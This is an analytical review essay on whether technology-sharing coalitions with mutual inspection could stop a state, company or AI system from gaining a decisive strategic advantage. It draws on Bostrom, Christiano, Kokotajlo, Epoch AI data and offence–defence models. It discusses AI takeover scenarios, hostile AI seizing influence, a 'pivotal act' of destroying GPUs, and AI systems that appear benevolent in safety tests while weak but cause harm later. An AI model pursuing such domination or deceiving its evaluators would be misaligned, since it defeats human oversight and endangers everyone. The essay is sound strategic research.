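# Whether mutual inspection and technology-sharing can stop a hostile actor from gaining a decisive strategic advantage

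## The proposal and what it assumes

Mutual inspection and technology-sharing is a proposal for keeping any one state, company, person or AI system from using a powerful new technology to dominate everyone else. Groups that accept limits on their own power would share what they know about the technology, open their laboratories and data centres to one another, and act together against anyone who tried to break away. The idea developed in the 1980s and 1990s around molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical manufacture of objects atom by atom. Most discussion now concerns advanced AI, and the closest evidence of how the proposal might work in practice comes from nuclear and biological arms control.

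Supporters worry about two dangers, and the obvious remedy for one tends to cause the other. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter of a book by Allison Duettmann, Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson, calls the danger from cheap weapons "small kills all". (The institute is a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology and other emerging technologies.) Building a nuclear weapon takes special materials and a large industrial effort. But making strands of DNA may soon become so cheap that a person could print deadly proteins or cells at home, and atom-by-atom manufacturing would let ordinary people build new weapons from ordinary materials. Mass destruction may then require only one person, among several billion, who wants it and can get the means.

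To watch everyone in contact with dangerous technology and stop them quickly, a world authority would need surveillance and weapons on a scale that no government has had. The three writers think this could be worse than the original problem. So much power would attract the people who most want it, and honest officials would become targets for extortion. Following the economist Robin Hanson, they add that if a single authority destroyed itself, no other power would be left to carry on. Even trying to set one up is dangerous, because states that feared a takeover would have reason to strike first.

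The same two worries recur in the debate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, asks whether AGI would overturn the nuclear balance between great powers or mainly give more actors the means to cause destruction.

### What makes an advantage decisive

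The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the danger of a single dominant power its usual name, a "decisive strategic advantage". *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary for an online reading group, describes this as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". Bostrom distinguishes it from a singleton, his word for a world order with one decision-making body at the top that no one can overturn. Creating a singleton is one way a project might use a decisive strategic advantage, so whether a project will get the advantage and whether it will use it are separate questions.

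An ordinary lead is much less than a decisive strategic advantage. The United States tested a nuclear bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union in 1949, so for four years the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not come to rule the world. Whether it could have done so is open to dispute. One commenter on Grace's summary thought that an early attack on Soviet cities, followed by rapid production of more bombs, might have been enough. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Both applied the right test, which is whether the side with the lead could prevail against all the opposition it would meet.

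Gaining a decisive strategic advantage looks very hard for a small group. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting note to the same page, estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Even a 1,000-fold rise, he wrote, would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. A reader objected that the team need not match the whole economy, since it might be enough to overpower the main armies or to steal wealth faster than others could create it. Christiano answered that a rich but militarily weak firm is more likely to have its assets seized than to seize other people's.

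People who expect AI to give one party a decisive advantage usually have in mind an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better successors and research speeds up enormously. Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong discuss this idea in a 2011 abstract. A rival a few months behind could then be many generations behind in technology. Suppose, for illustration, that two parties follow the same path of growth six months apart. If capability doubles every two years, the leader is about 19 per cent ahead. If it doubles every month, the leader is ahead by a factor of 64. Shulman and Armstrong think a gap of many generations is far more likely to let the leader safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival than any single step in weapons technology. A rival facing slightly better drones, for instance, can fall back on older weapons, including nuclear ones.

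Experts disagree about whether AI will give any actor a decisive strategic advantage. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sort their views into three groups in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. On the "dominance" view, the first actor to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best human minds, could easily neutralise every opponent's defences and then keep its position. People who hold the "extinction" view expect AI to advance about as fast but doubt that anyone will control it, so they see the AI itself as the threat. On the "replacement" view, AI takes over much human work but doesn't give anyone a military technology that defeats all others. If this last view is correct, the proposal guards against something that would not have happened anyway.

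How decisive an advantage is depends on what everyone else has. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopaedia-style entry, gives the example of a technology that would have let its holder conquer the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. Much of the case for sharing rests on this, because it means a coalition can remove a decisive advantage by bringing the other parties up to a comparable level, without taking anything from the holder.

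Two lesser positions are easy to confuse with a decisive advantage. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala (2019) introduced the term "major strategic advantage" for a level of capability that poses a catastrophic risk to human society, which he defines as ten million deaths or more. An AI system could reach that level without being able to rule anyone. An actor could also be able to destroy civilisation but be weak in every other respect. If it used that power and perished too, it would have dominated nobody. Several states can already devastate any opponent, but none can rule the others because each would suffer retaliation. A coalition might therefore prevent domination and still leave its members exposed to a catastrophe.

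### Pro-social groups and anti-social actors

The proposal requires a way to decide whom to share technology with. A pro-social group is a state, company or other body that accepts limits on its own power and wants others to survive and prosper. An anti-social actor is a person, group, state or AI system that would use a technological lead to dominate or destroy others. Intentions can't be inspected, so groups have to be judged by whether they open their work to outsiders and whether they keep to the rules once they are strong enough to ignore them.

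Past good conduct is only partial evidence of future conduct. Shulman and Armstrong point out that many AI systems could appear benevolent in safety tests while they are weak, then do great harm once they are stronger. An actor's good character may not prevent misuse either. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson give the example of Google, whose employees shared an ethic of not being evil. The company still gathered a vast store of personal information, which a foreign state hacked and the American government demanded through national security letters.

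Membership is also contested because the same act can look like rescue to one side and conquest to the other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has argued for building a single well-aligned AGI that would carry out a "pivotal act", such as destroying all the world's GPUs (the specialised chips that run AI), so that no dangerous AGI could follow. *Morality as Cooperation Part I*, an essay on AI and human cooperation, calls that aim "profoundly anti-social". The same difficulty arises with states. Amadori and colleagues report that some adherents of the dominance view hope a coalition of democracies aligned with the United States will stay ahead in AI and then press other countries into a non-proliferation regime. Its members would presumably call such a coalition pro-social, but the Chinese government could well see it as what the proposal is supposed to prevent. A workable agreement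 would have to specify what members must do and allow, since relying on the label "pro-social" alone would admit and exclude the wrong parties.

### Where the idea comes from

K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised molecular nanotechnology, described "active shields" in *Engines of Creation* (1986). These would be widely deployed defensive machines that find and stop dangerous self-copying devices, much as white blood cells fight an infection. Five years later he returned to the political side of the problem in a book with Peterson and Gayle Pergamit. One of its chapters, Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, describes a scenario in which Japan builds the first molecular manipulator and keeps its methods secret. A French laboratory soon succeeds by a somewhat different method, the United States follows a year later, and both also keep their methods secret. Strategists in every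 country discover that a power with superior technology could make a safe pre-emptive move against all its opponents. Defences seem possible in principle, "but not in time". Commercial rivalry and secrecy are enough to start the race, even though no great power in the story is particularly hostile and all have been at peace for years.

The Foresight Institute chapter *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* warns that someone will eventually escape arms control and build novel weapons, which is a reason to prepare defences as well as prohibitions. It also observes that the people who carry out surveillance are often poorly monitored themselves. In an early paper on nanotechnology and security in the Foresight Institute archive, Mark Gubrud concluded that the world would ultimately need an integrated international security system, and that pursuing peace through unilateral strength pointed towards another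 world war.

The idea of mutual inspection comes mostly from the science-fiction writer David Brin. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), he expected cameras to become cheap and ubiquitous whatever the law said, and argued that ordinary people should be able to watch the powerful as closely as the powerful watch them. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson adopt the principle but warn that even if everyone can see everything, some parties have the resources to analyse far more of it than others, which gives them power over time. They would prefer encrypted monitoring that reveals only violations.

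The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro applied the idea to AI. When asked about malicious systems at Stanford in October 2007, he suggested a large population of humans and AIs living under a kind of constitution, in which each member had an interest in stopping any other member that broke the rules. According to a reader's transcription under Grace's summary, he said that humans would probably be too slow to supervise AIs, but that AIs could monitor each other.

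Several writers had called for regulation to slow the development of human-level AI and allow time to make it safe. Others replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such attempt, and cited the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) examined how AI differs from nuclear weapons, so that neither side could settle the question by citing the nuclear record alone. In a later abstract, Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states would gain more from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to coordinate. The gains would come from averting a race, taking more care over safety and sharing the benefits among all powers.

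The fullest recent statement of the proposal is the book by Duettmann, Miller and Peterson, which Duettmann revised and shortened in *Gaming the Future* (2024). The book starts from voluntary cooperation. People and institutions want different things and tend to agree only to exchanges they expect to benefit from, so a world that runs on consent should drift towards changes that help some without harming others. Defence has to respect voluntary cooperation too, so the book favours many separate systems that check one another ("multipolar active shields") over one protector with a monopoly of force.

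### The argument in seven premises

Together, these writers' reasons for thinking that a coalition could stop a hostile actor amount to seven premises, though no writer sets them out as a formal argument.

1. Groups that pool technology keep up with any outsider. The outsider to worry about is a hoarder, which keeps its own advances secret while using whatever the others publish or leak. Christiano's version of the premise is that a small group with a technological advantage will normally still do research more slowly than the rest of the world, and that even in war coalitions tend to widen sharing until only a handful of factions remain.

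2. With comparable technology, defenders can contain attackers. Equal access is little help if one successful attack costs far less than protecting everybody against it.

3. Groups gain more from sharing and restraint than from racing. An analysis of AI verification in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and foreign policy, stresses that verification cannot create a mutual interest in restraint where none exists. That interest has to come from the stakes themselves.

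4. Inspection can detect forbidden work. Nuclear weapons programmes need rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, whereas AI research needs only skilled people and computers.

5. The secrets that inspection exposes are a price the parties will pay. As *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains, states need transparency to be sure of one another's compliance, and the information that provides it can also do them harm.

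6. The other members can stop a cheater before its lead becomes decisive. A state that breaks a nuclear treaty can expect punishment afterwards. Shulman and Armstrong's worry is that a secret intelligence explosion could leave the violator strong enough to withstand any sanctions.

7. The coalition does not itself become the dominant power. Members that together control the best technology, and the right to inspect everyone who uses it, hold much of what a would-be ruler of the world would need.

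If all seven hold, neither an outsider nor a treacherous member can gain a decisive strategic advantage, and the coalition has not taken one for itself.

The conclusion needs every premise, because each closes a different route to domination. Perfect inspection among members does not stop an outsider who advances faster than all of them. Detecting every violation within a day does not help if the violator needs only an hour to gain a decisive advantage, and a well-designed treaty protects nobody if the states that matter refuse to sign it. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the general rule that an outcome requiring several conditions together can be no more probable than the least probable of them, and is often much less probable. If each of the seven premises has a 90 per cent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.9 to the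 seventh power, or about 48 per cent. That chance can be as high as 90 per cent if the premises tend to hold or fail together, and it falls to 30 per cent if their failures never overlap.

These premises affect one another. More intrusive inspection makes the fourth easier to satisfy but the fifth harder, because inspectors who see more also learn more secrets. Giving the coalition the means to crush a cheater quickly makes the sixth easier to satisfy but the seventh harder. Most of the premises can also hold in part, so a partial failure may only narrow the conclusion. For example, a coalition that could detect large AI projects but not small ones would still be worth having if only large ones could produce a decisive lead.

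## Whether groups that share can outpace one that hoards

Whether a coalition can keep up with an outsider depends partly on how fast the technology is changing. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the front-runner's lead with the time it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If that transition takes a week and the nearest rival is six months behind, the front-runner finishes before anyone else has started. If it takes thirty years, several projects go through it at the same time, and a six-month lead matters little. A transition lasting months or a few years could produce either outcome.

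Rivals also learn from whoever is ahead. They hire its staff, read its papers, take its products apart and spy on it, so Bostrom weighs the lead against the speed of this diffusion too. A hoarder is the hard case for the first premise, because it slows the spread of its own knowledge while still learning from others.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gives a general reason to expect the larger side to keep its lead. Suppose that an AI system with hostile goals controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the other 99. They could divide into 99 groups, each as large as the AI and each using whatever strategy works best for it. By symmetry, every group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so people as a whole should keep about 99 per cent. This works only if the strategy-stealing assumption holds, which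 is that for any strategy the AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similar-sized group of people has an equally good one. Christiano was writing about AI with goals its makers did not intend, but a hoarding company or state can take the AI's place in the argument.

The name comes from game theory. In some two-player games, an extra move never hurts the player who makes it. If the second player had a winning strategy in such a game, the first player could make an arbitrary move and then use that strategy too. Both would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy.

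Real competition is less symmetrical, and Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may learn to build very capable AI before they learn to build AI that does what they want. Building the most capable system possible would then serve the system's goals, and nobody with different goals could benefit from copying that strategy.

Other failures arise because people are easy to harm. People need a habitable world, so an opponent that doesn't can use weapons that hurt only them. It can also persuade them to abandon their aims. Reckless actors gain by taking risks with everyone's survival that a careful majority would refuse, and actors with simple goals may find it easier to join forces. Christiano also considers threats in bargaining, values that drift over generations, institutions that stop serving their owners, and odd incentives that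 would arise if the world were a simulation.

An ordinary difference in priorities may matter more to a coalition than most of these. If an AI with 1 per cent of all resources devotes everything it has to gaining influence, and people devote a tenth of what they have, the AI accounts for about 9 per cent of the total effort. A state that concentrated its budget on one secret project could likewise account for more of the effort than its size suggests, since the members of a coalition have pensions and hospitals to pay for. Their combined wealth overstates their strength unless they are prepared to spend it on the contest.

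The computer engineer Wei Dai also objected that people might not understand a subtle plan devised by an unconstrained AI well enough to copy it, and that an AI that deferred to its owners would inherit their mistakes. Christiano answered that the owners could ask their AI for something general, such as resources they could later use however they liked, and leave the details to it. But this requires the majority's AI to be about as good as its opponent's, which a hoarder is trying to prevent.

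### The case for the hoarder

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one project could come to dominate even without a sudden jump in capability. He restated the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage. By a soft takeoff he meant something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a 30-year technological lead was probably not enough to conquer the world for much of history, but probably was during and after the Industrial Revolution. If the necessary lead shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough in a soft takeoff, and leads of that length are fairly common today.

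The front-runner would hoard its discoveries to keep its lead. Its reputation would attract talent and investment, and it could lobby for regulations that held up competitors. Kokotajlo suggested that no country had managed this in the Industrial Revolution because its rivals had decades to steal its ideas and a whole economy to steal them from. A company in a soft takeoff would have to guard its ideas for only a few years.

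Christiano objected that a hoarder would cut itself off from most of the world's progress. Firms gain access to one another's private inventions mainly by paying for them, with money they raise by selling their own. A project that sold nothing would fall behind in chips, energy and data, which he thought drove AI progress more than clever individuals did. Kokotajlo replied that investors or a rich parent company could support a project for several years, and that armed forces routinely hoard technology.

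The finances of AI companies partly support Kokotajlo's view. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) says that outside investment, rather than revenue, pays for most of what the leading laboratories spend. Investors presumably expect sales eventually, so a company can hoard only until they lose patience. A state could hoard for longer. Christiano accepted that a major power might pull ahead of the others technologically and eventually win a war easily.

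By 2021 Kokotajlo had realized that his own argument confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project is 30 ideas ahead of a rival that gains 10 a year, which is a three-year lead. Once the rival gains 100 a year, the same 30 ideas give the project a lead of less than four months, and it would need to hoard 300 to stay three years ahead.

Kokotajlo compared the two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If each project kept its ideas to itself, the distance between the cars would grow but the gap in seconds would stay the same. If the leader instead made only 10 per cent of its new discoveries itself and took the rest from public sources, the gap in seconds would shrink dramatically. Most of the acceleration would then come from ideas available to both projects, like a wind pushing both cars equally. Kokotajlo concluded that holding a three-year lead throughout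 a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century.

This helps the first premise a good deal, because the more a hoarder relies on other people's work, the less its own secrets set it apart from them. But readers of *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* found gaps in the correction too. One asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time, and Kokotajlo admitted that his model was crude here. Another suggested that leaks and espionage would not speed up as much as research, since they depend on people and institutions. A human spy, for example, would still need time to rise through an organisation. Kokotajlo agreed, and thought a decisive lead was probably more likely in an AI takeoff than in earlier accelerations. He guessed that a company doing about 30 per cent of all strategically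 relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would have enough for a decisive lead.

### How much leakage a coalition can stand

Kokotajlo doubted that a coalition could keep its work from a hoarder. A company can, with difficulty, keep trade secrets from the rest of the economy, but the rest of the economy has so many people that some will leak or sell secrets to the company. To prevent this, a coalition would probably have to put its research under the control of a few people.

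A calculation with illustrative numbers gives a sense of how much leakage matters. Five equal groups share all their research. Each would move at a speed of 1 on its own, but 60 per cent of each additional group's work duplicates what the pool already has, so together they move at 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6. A hoarder works at 1.5 on its own and also absorbs a fraction *a* of the pool's output through leaks. Its total speed is 1.5 + 2.6*a*, which exceeds the pool's when *a* is above about 0.42.

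If the five groups kept their work to themselves, the hoarder would be half as fast again as each of them. If they share and nothing leaks, each of them has the benefit of research that moves 73 per cent faster than the hoarder's. If half of the pool's output leaks, the hoarder moves at 2.8 and gains about four weeks on the pool in a year. If everything leaks it gains about seven months a year. (A member that secretly withheld its own work would have this full access from the start.)

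The threshold depends heavily on the size of the coalition and on how much its members duplicate one another's work.

| Coalition | Speed of the pool | Leakage at which a hoarder working at 1.5 draws level |
|---|---|---|
| Five groups, no duplication | 5.0 | 70% |
| Five groups, 60% duplicated | 2.6 | 42% |
| Five groups, 80% duplicated | 1.8 | 17% |
| Ten groups, 60% duplicated | 4.6 | 67% |
| Two groups, 60% duplicated | 1.4 | Hoarder already ahead |

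A large coalition with varied research can therefore survive a lot of leakage, unlike a small one whose members all pursue the same results. Secrecy also slows the coalition. If the five groups share only 70 per cent as much with one another to prevent leaks, each moves at 2.12 instead of 2.6. The hoarder then draws level at 29 per cent leakage instead of 42, so the restriction helps only if it cuts leakage by more than about 13 percentage points. Sharing inside the coalition helps against a hoarder only if little of the shared work gets out, and the easiest ways to prevent leaks also reduce the sharing.

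### Whether research speeds add up

One problem with adding research speeds together, as the calculation does, is that the hoarder will already have discovered some of what leaks to it. If 60 per cent of its own work duplicates the pool's, it already has 0.9 of the pool's 2.6. Leaks can then add at most 1.7, and the threshold rises from 0.42 to about 0.65. If everything leaks, the hoarder still comes out ahead, because it knows everything the pool knows and has its own secrets as well.

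Economists often describe research with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI. In a common version, the rate of progress is proportional to *L*^λ × *A*^φ, where *L* is the amount of research effort and *A* is the existing level of technology. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers get in one another's way or repeat one another's work. If λ were about 0.59, five groups that share would progress 2.6 times as fast as one group alone. A hoarder would then need about twice the staff of a single member to progress 1.5 times as fast as that member.

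When two parties put in equal effort but one starts ahead, the exponent φ determines whether the lead grows or shrinks. If φ is below 1, percentage growth slows as technology advances, so the leader slows down first and the laggard closes the gap in percentage terms. If φ is above 1, growth speeds up instead, and the leader pulls further ahead. Economists have found values well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Studies of software and AI algorithms also put φ below 1, unless further feedback adds to it.

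Ideas are also of limited use without the computers to run them on. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that improvements in AI algorithms have helped mainly at large scale. In their extreme case, the available compute sets a point beyond which better algorithms add nothing. A hoarder short of chips could then steal the coalition's best methods and gain little from them. Likewise, a coalition that shared every paper but had few chips could still lose to an outsider with more.

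A coalition may also have the most to save on compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research compute on final training runs and the rest on experiments. If rival laboratories are running many of the same experiments, telling one another which ones failed would free a lot of compute for new work. But estimates of how far extra researchers can make up for scarce compute have been inconclusive, so no one can say with confidence how much faster a group of AI laboratories would progress than its largest member would alone.

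### The gap between open and closed models

The gap between open-weight and closed models is some evidence of how long a private lead in AI lasts. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model's trained parameters, while the developer of a closed model keeps its parameters private and sells access. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

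They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open model then available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test is generous to open models, since one counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of resampled sets of scores. When they required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. The average difference in ECI score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

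The gap is similar in cyber tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, recent open models from two Chinese developers, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, found Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, significantly weaker than the most recent frontier models.

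It isn't clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. It narrowed on AISI's cyber tasks, but on the ECI it grew from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in 2026. Individual cases vary more. An open model took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

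Open and closed developers only loosely resemble a coalition and a hoarder. Open developers share their models with everyone, including people who misuse them and the closed companies, so in the earlier calculation a closed company can absorb nearly everything in the open models. Closed companies may be ahead because of their secrets or because they spend more. Still, the figures suggest that developers who are behind can catch up with much less compute. In Epoch AI's data, the open model Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with less than a tenth of the estimated training compute. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but the difference is large enough to suggest that much of what it takes to build a frontier model becomes available to others within months.

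The practical effect of such a gap depends on the pace of progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. If horizons double about every four months, a system four months ahead can handle tasks twice as long, so it might manage a two-day job when the laggard could manage only a one-day job. With a six-month lead, the tasks would be 2.8 times as long, and with a seven-month lead, 3.4 times.

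Neither Epoch AI's figure nor AISI's shows whether such a lead is decisive. Four months is just inside Kokotajlo's range of 0.3 to 3 years, but the bottom of that range applies only if progress is about 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution. Benchmarks also don't measure how long it takes to turn a better model into factories and weapons. The true gap may be wider than four months, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. Leading companies also do not always release their most capable models, and a hoarder's best system would not appear in the data at all.

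A rival's existing weapons may matter more than a lead of a few months in software. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that even an early artificial superintelligence (ASI) would struggle to disable a nuclear arsenal. States can disconnect their command systems from outside networks, and an attempt to sabotage every missile would probably leave dozens of warheads for retaliation. Delaney also thinks that no threshold gives supremacy to whoever crosses it a week early. The outcome depends on the size of the gap, and a country whose AI always stays nearly as good as the leader's is unlikely to lose its independence.

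### Automated AI research

These gaps date from a time when people still directed most AI research. Delaney sets out the case that a small lead could expand rapidly in an intelligence explosion, once one side automates that research. Only that side would have the better models, so unless they leaked, the speed-up would not help its rivals the way public discoveries do. This would weaken the reason Kokotajlo gave for expecting leads to shrink.

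More capable AI helps researchers improve algorithms, and better algorithms make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate how strong this feedback must be for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips. That happens if each improvement leads to a proportionally larger one. They measure algorithmic efficiency by how little computing it takes to reach a given level of capability. Both efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year, so they assume that 1 per cent more research effort eventually yields about 1 per cent more efficiency. An efficiency gain of about 15 per cent adds one point to the ECI, so the loop sustains itself if one more ECI point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent.

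Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual effect at 9 per cent per point. They start from a survey in which Anthropic engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. A gain of 9 per cent per point compounds to a factor of four over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated, so the true effect may be well below 9 per cent. But the effect also seems to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

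Feedback too weak to sustain itself can still enlarge a lead. With the 9 per cent figure in the same model, a party with a lasting 10 per cent advantage in staff and chips would eventually have algorithms about 24 per cent more efficient than its rival's, compared with 10 per cent without the feedback.

Private access to a better model could also reverse the result of the earlier illustration. If each point raises research productivity by 9 per cent, the 8-point gap between open and closed models would double a group's productivity. A hoarder with the better model would then work at 3 instead of 1.5 and outpace the pool of five, at 2.6, even if nothing leaked to the hoarder. This probably exaggerates the effect, because the engineers' figure is likely to be too high and because making staff more productive speeds up only part of the research. But it shows that a coalition of groups that are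 behind can't rely only on having more members.

Several things could stop the feedback before it made a lead decisive. Research could run short of good training data or chips for experiments. AI might speed up some parts of the work until the parts it can't help with limit progress, so growth would spurt and then slow. Cunningham and colleagues also think that acceleration is more likely at first in narrow tasks with easily checked results, such as software and mathematics, than across the whole economy. A company could then improve its own algorithms much faster than its rivals without gaining much economic or military power. Even so, they warn that fairly small differences in technical skill between companies could lead to very large differences in power.

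A laggard might also keep up by stealing the leader's models. Delaney notes that if the leader fails to secure them, a rival might be able to keep stealing them until late in an intelligence explosion, so that a large gap never opens. He adds that a rival with much less compute might not be competitive even with the same models. A coalition with most of the world's chips is therefore much better placed to catch up with a hoarder than one with most of its researchers but not most of its chips.

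A coalition that shares technology is most likely to outpace a hoarder when it includes the current front-runners. Automated research then favours the coalition, and the hoarder starts from behind with whatever it can steal. If the strongest developer stays outside, the others may keep pace while progress is gradual and ideas spread within months, but this becomes less likely as more of the research depends on models that only the leader has. Front-runners have the least to gain from other people's technology, so they would need another reason to join, such as getting others to show restraint in exchange for technology, which Stafford and Trager have modelled.

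## Whether shared technology helps defenders more than attackers

Keeping pace with a hostile actor protects a coalition only if comparable technology is enough to stop an attack. Strong encryption takes little computing power to use and is very hard to break, so spreading it mostly helps people protect themselves. Spreading a cheap recipe for a deadly, contagious virus would mostly help attackers, because one person could release the virus and billions would need protection from it. The second premise depends on the most important technologies being more like encryption, or on the coalition being able to make them that way.

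### The many-defenders argument

When OpenAI's founders launched it in December 2015, they thought AI would be safest if many people had it. They wrote on its website that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" (quoted in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI*, 2015). The co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, explained why in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. The blogger Scott Alexander quoted and criticised the interview in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015).

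Levy asked whether "Dr. Evil" could use OpenAI's work. Altman replied that humanity keeps its bad members in check because most people are good and can act together, and he expected many AIs to restrain the occasional bad actor in the same way. He was more worried about a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it malfunctioned or Dr. Evil got hold of it. Altman also said that people who adapted OpenAI's work would not have to share the result. A hostile actor could therefore build on that work in private, so the argument depends on enough other users being alert and able to stop them.

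Alexander answered with a story in which a group of well-meaning people in the 1920s, afraid that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, designs one that needs no uranium. Anyone can build it from car parts, but a small mistake in assembly blows up half the planet. The group posts instructions to every household, and within a week both halves of the planet have been destroyed. The danger in this story comes from careless people as well as evil ones. In AI, a careful developer who publishes her discoveries and then stops to test them gives a careless rival everything he needs to go ahead without testing.

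Alexander also doubted that sharing would help when one company's dominance was most frightening. If AI advances slowly, he argued, a government can see a company becoming too powerful and break it up. If AI advances so fast that a company could defeat the American military before anyone reacted, publishing the research gives a malicious actor the same opportunity. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's first researchers, accepted part of this argument. In a passage that Willison (2024) reproduces, he wrote that if AI improved very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. He thought OpenAI should share AI's benefits with everyone but become less open about the science as it got closer to building AI.

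Sharing can also leave a careful developer less time to make its AI safe. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, supposes that making an AI safe takes six months of work, which can begin only when the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a long lead can do this work without being overtaken. If everyone has the same algorithms and code, some rival will probably be close behind, and a larger group of rivals is more likely to include one who would go ahead without the safeguards. The same problem arises if a safe system runs more slowly than an unsafe one.

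Bostrom agrees with Musk that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise AI. But he doubts that AIs would restrain one another for people's benefit, even if there were many of them. He notes that competition among modern humans did little for other hominid species. Developers who start from the same published code may also build in the same flaw, so that their systems all fail together. A coalition that shares its designs would have this problem too, unless its members kept some of their systems different.

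In a simple model from Bostrom's paper, sharing reduces the advantage of size. A project needs several separate ideas, and every researcher has the same small chance of finding each one. Suppose that over some period a lone researcher has a 1 per cent chance of finding any given idea and a team of 100 has a 63 per cent chance. If the project needs three unpublished ideas, the team is about 250,000 times as likely to finish as the lone researcher. If two of the three are already public, the team is only 63 times as likely.

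That matters less if the last step also takes a large data centre. Alexander gives this as one reason his fears have eased since 2015 in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He and other critics had imagined AI as a set of algorithms that could leak. In practice, people who download an open model can use it but don't have the means to improve it into a new frontier model.

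### How the balance changes as both sides invest

International-relations scholars use the term "offence–defence balance" for the relative ease of attacking and defending. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a defence that cost $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1 in the defender's favour.

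Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this ratio can change simply because both sides spend more. A wall along half a border is not much use because the attacker can go round it, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful. France did not extend the Maginot Line, its chain of fortifications facing Germany, along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost. Germany planned its invasion to take advantage of the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defenders would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

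They model an invasion in which the attacker can strike at any of ten points and needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. At most one unit of force can usefully fight at each point. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly, while the attacker concentrates its forces. If each army has 1 unit, then by their formula 0.8 of a unit breaks through. With 2 or 3 units each, 1.2 units break through. With 4 units each, the amount falls back to 0.8, and with 5 it falls to zero because the defender is now strong enough at every point.

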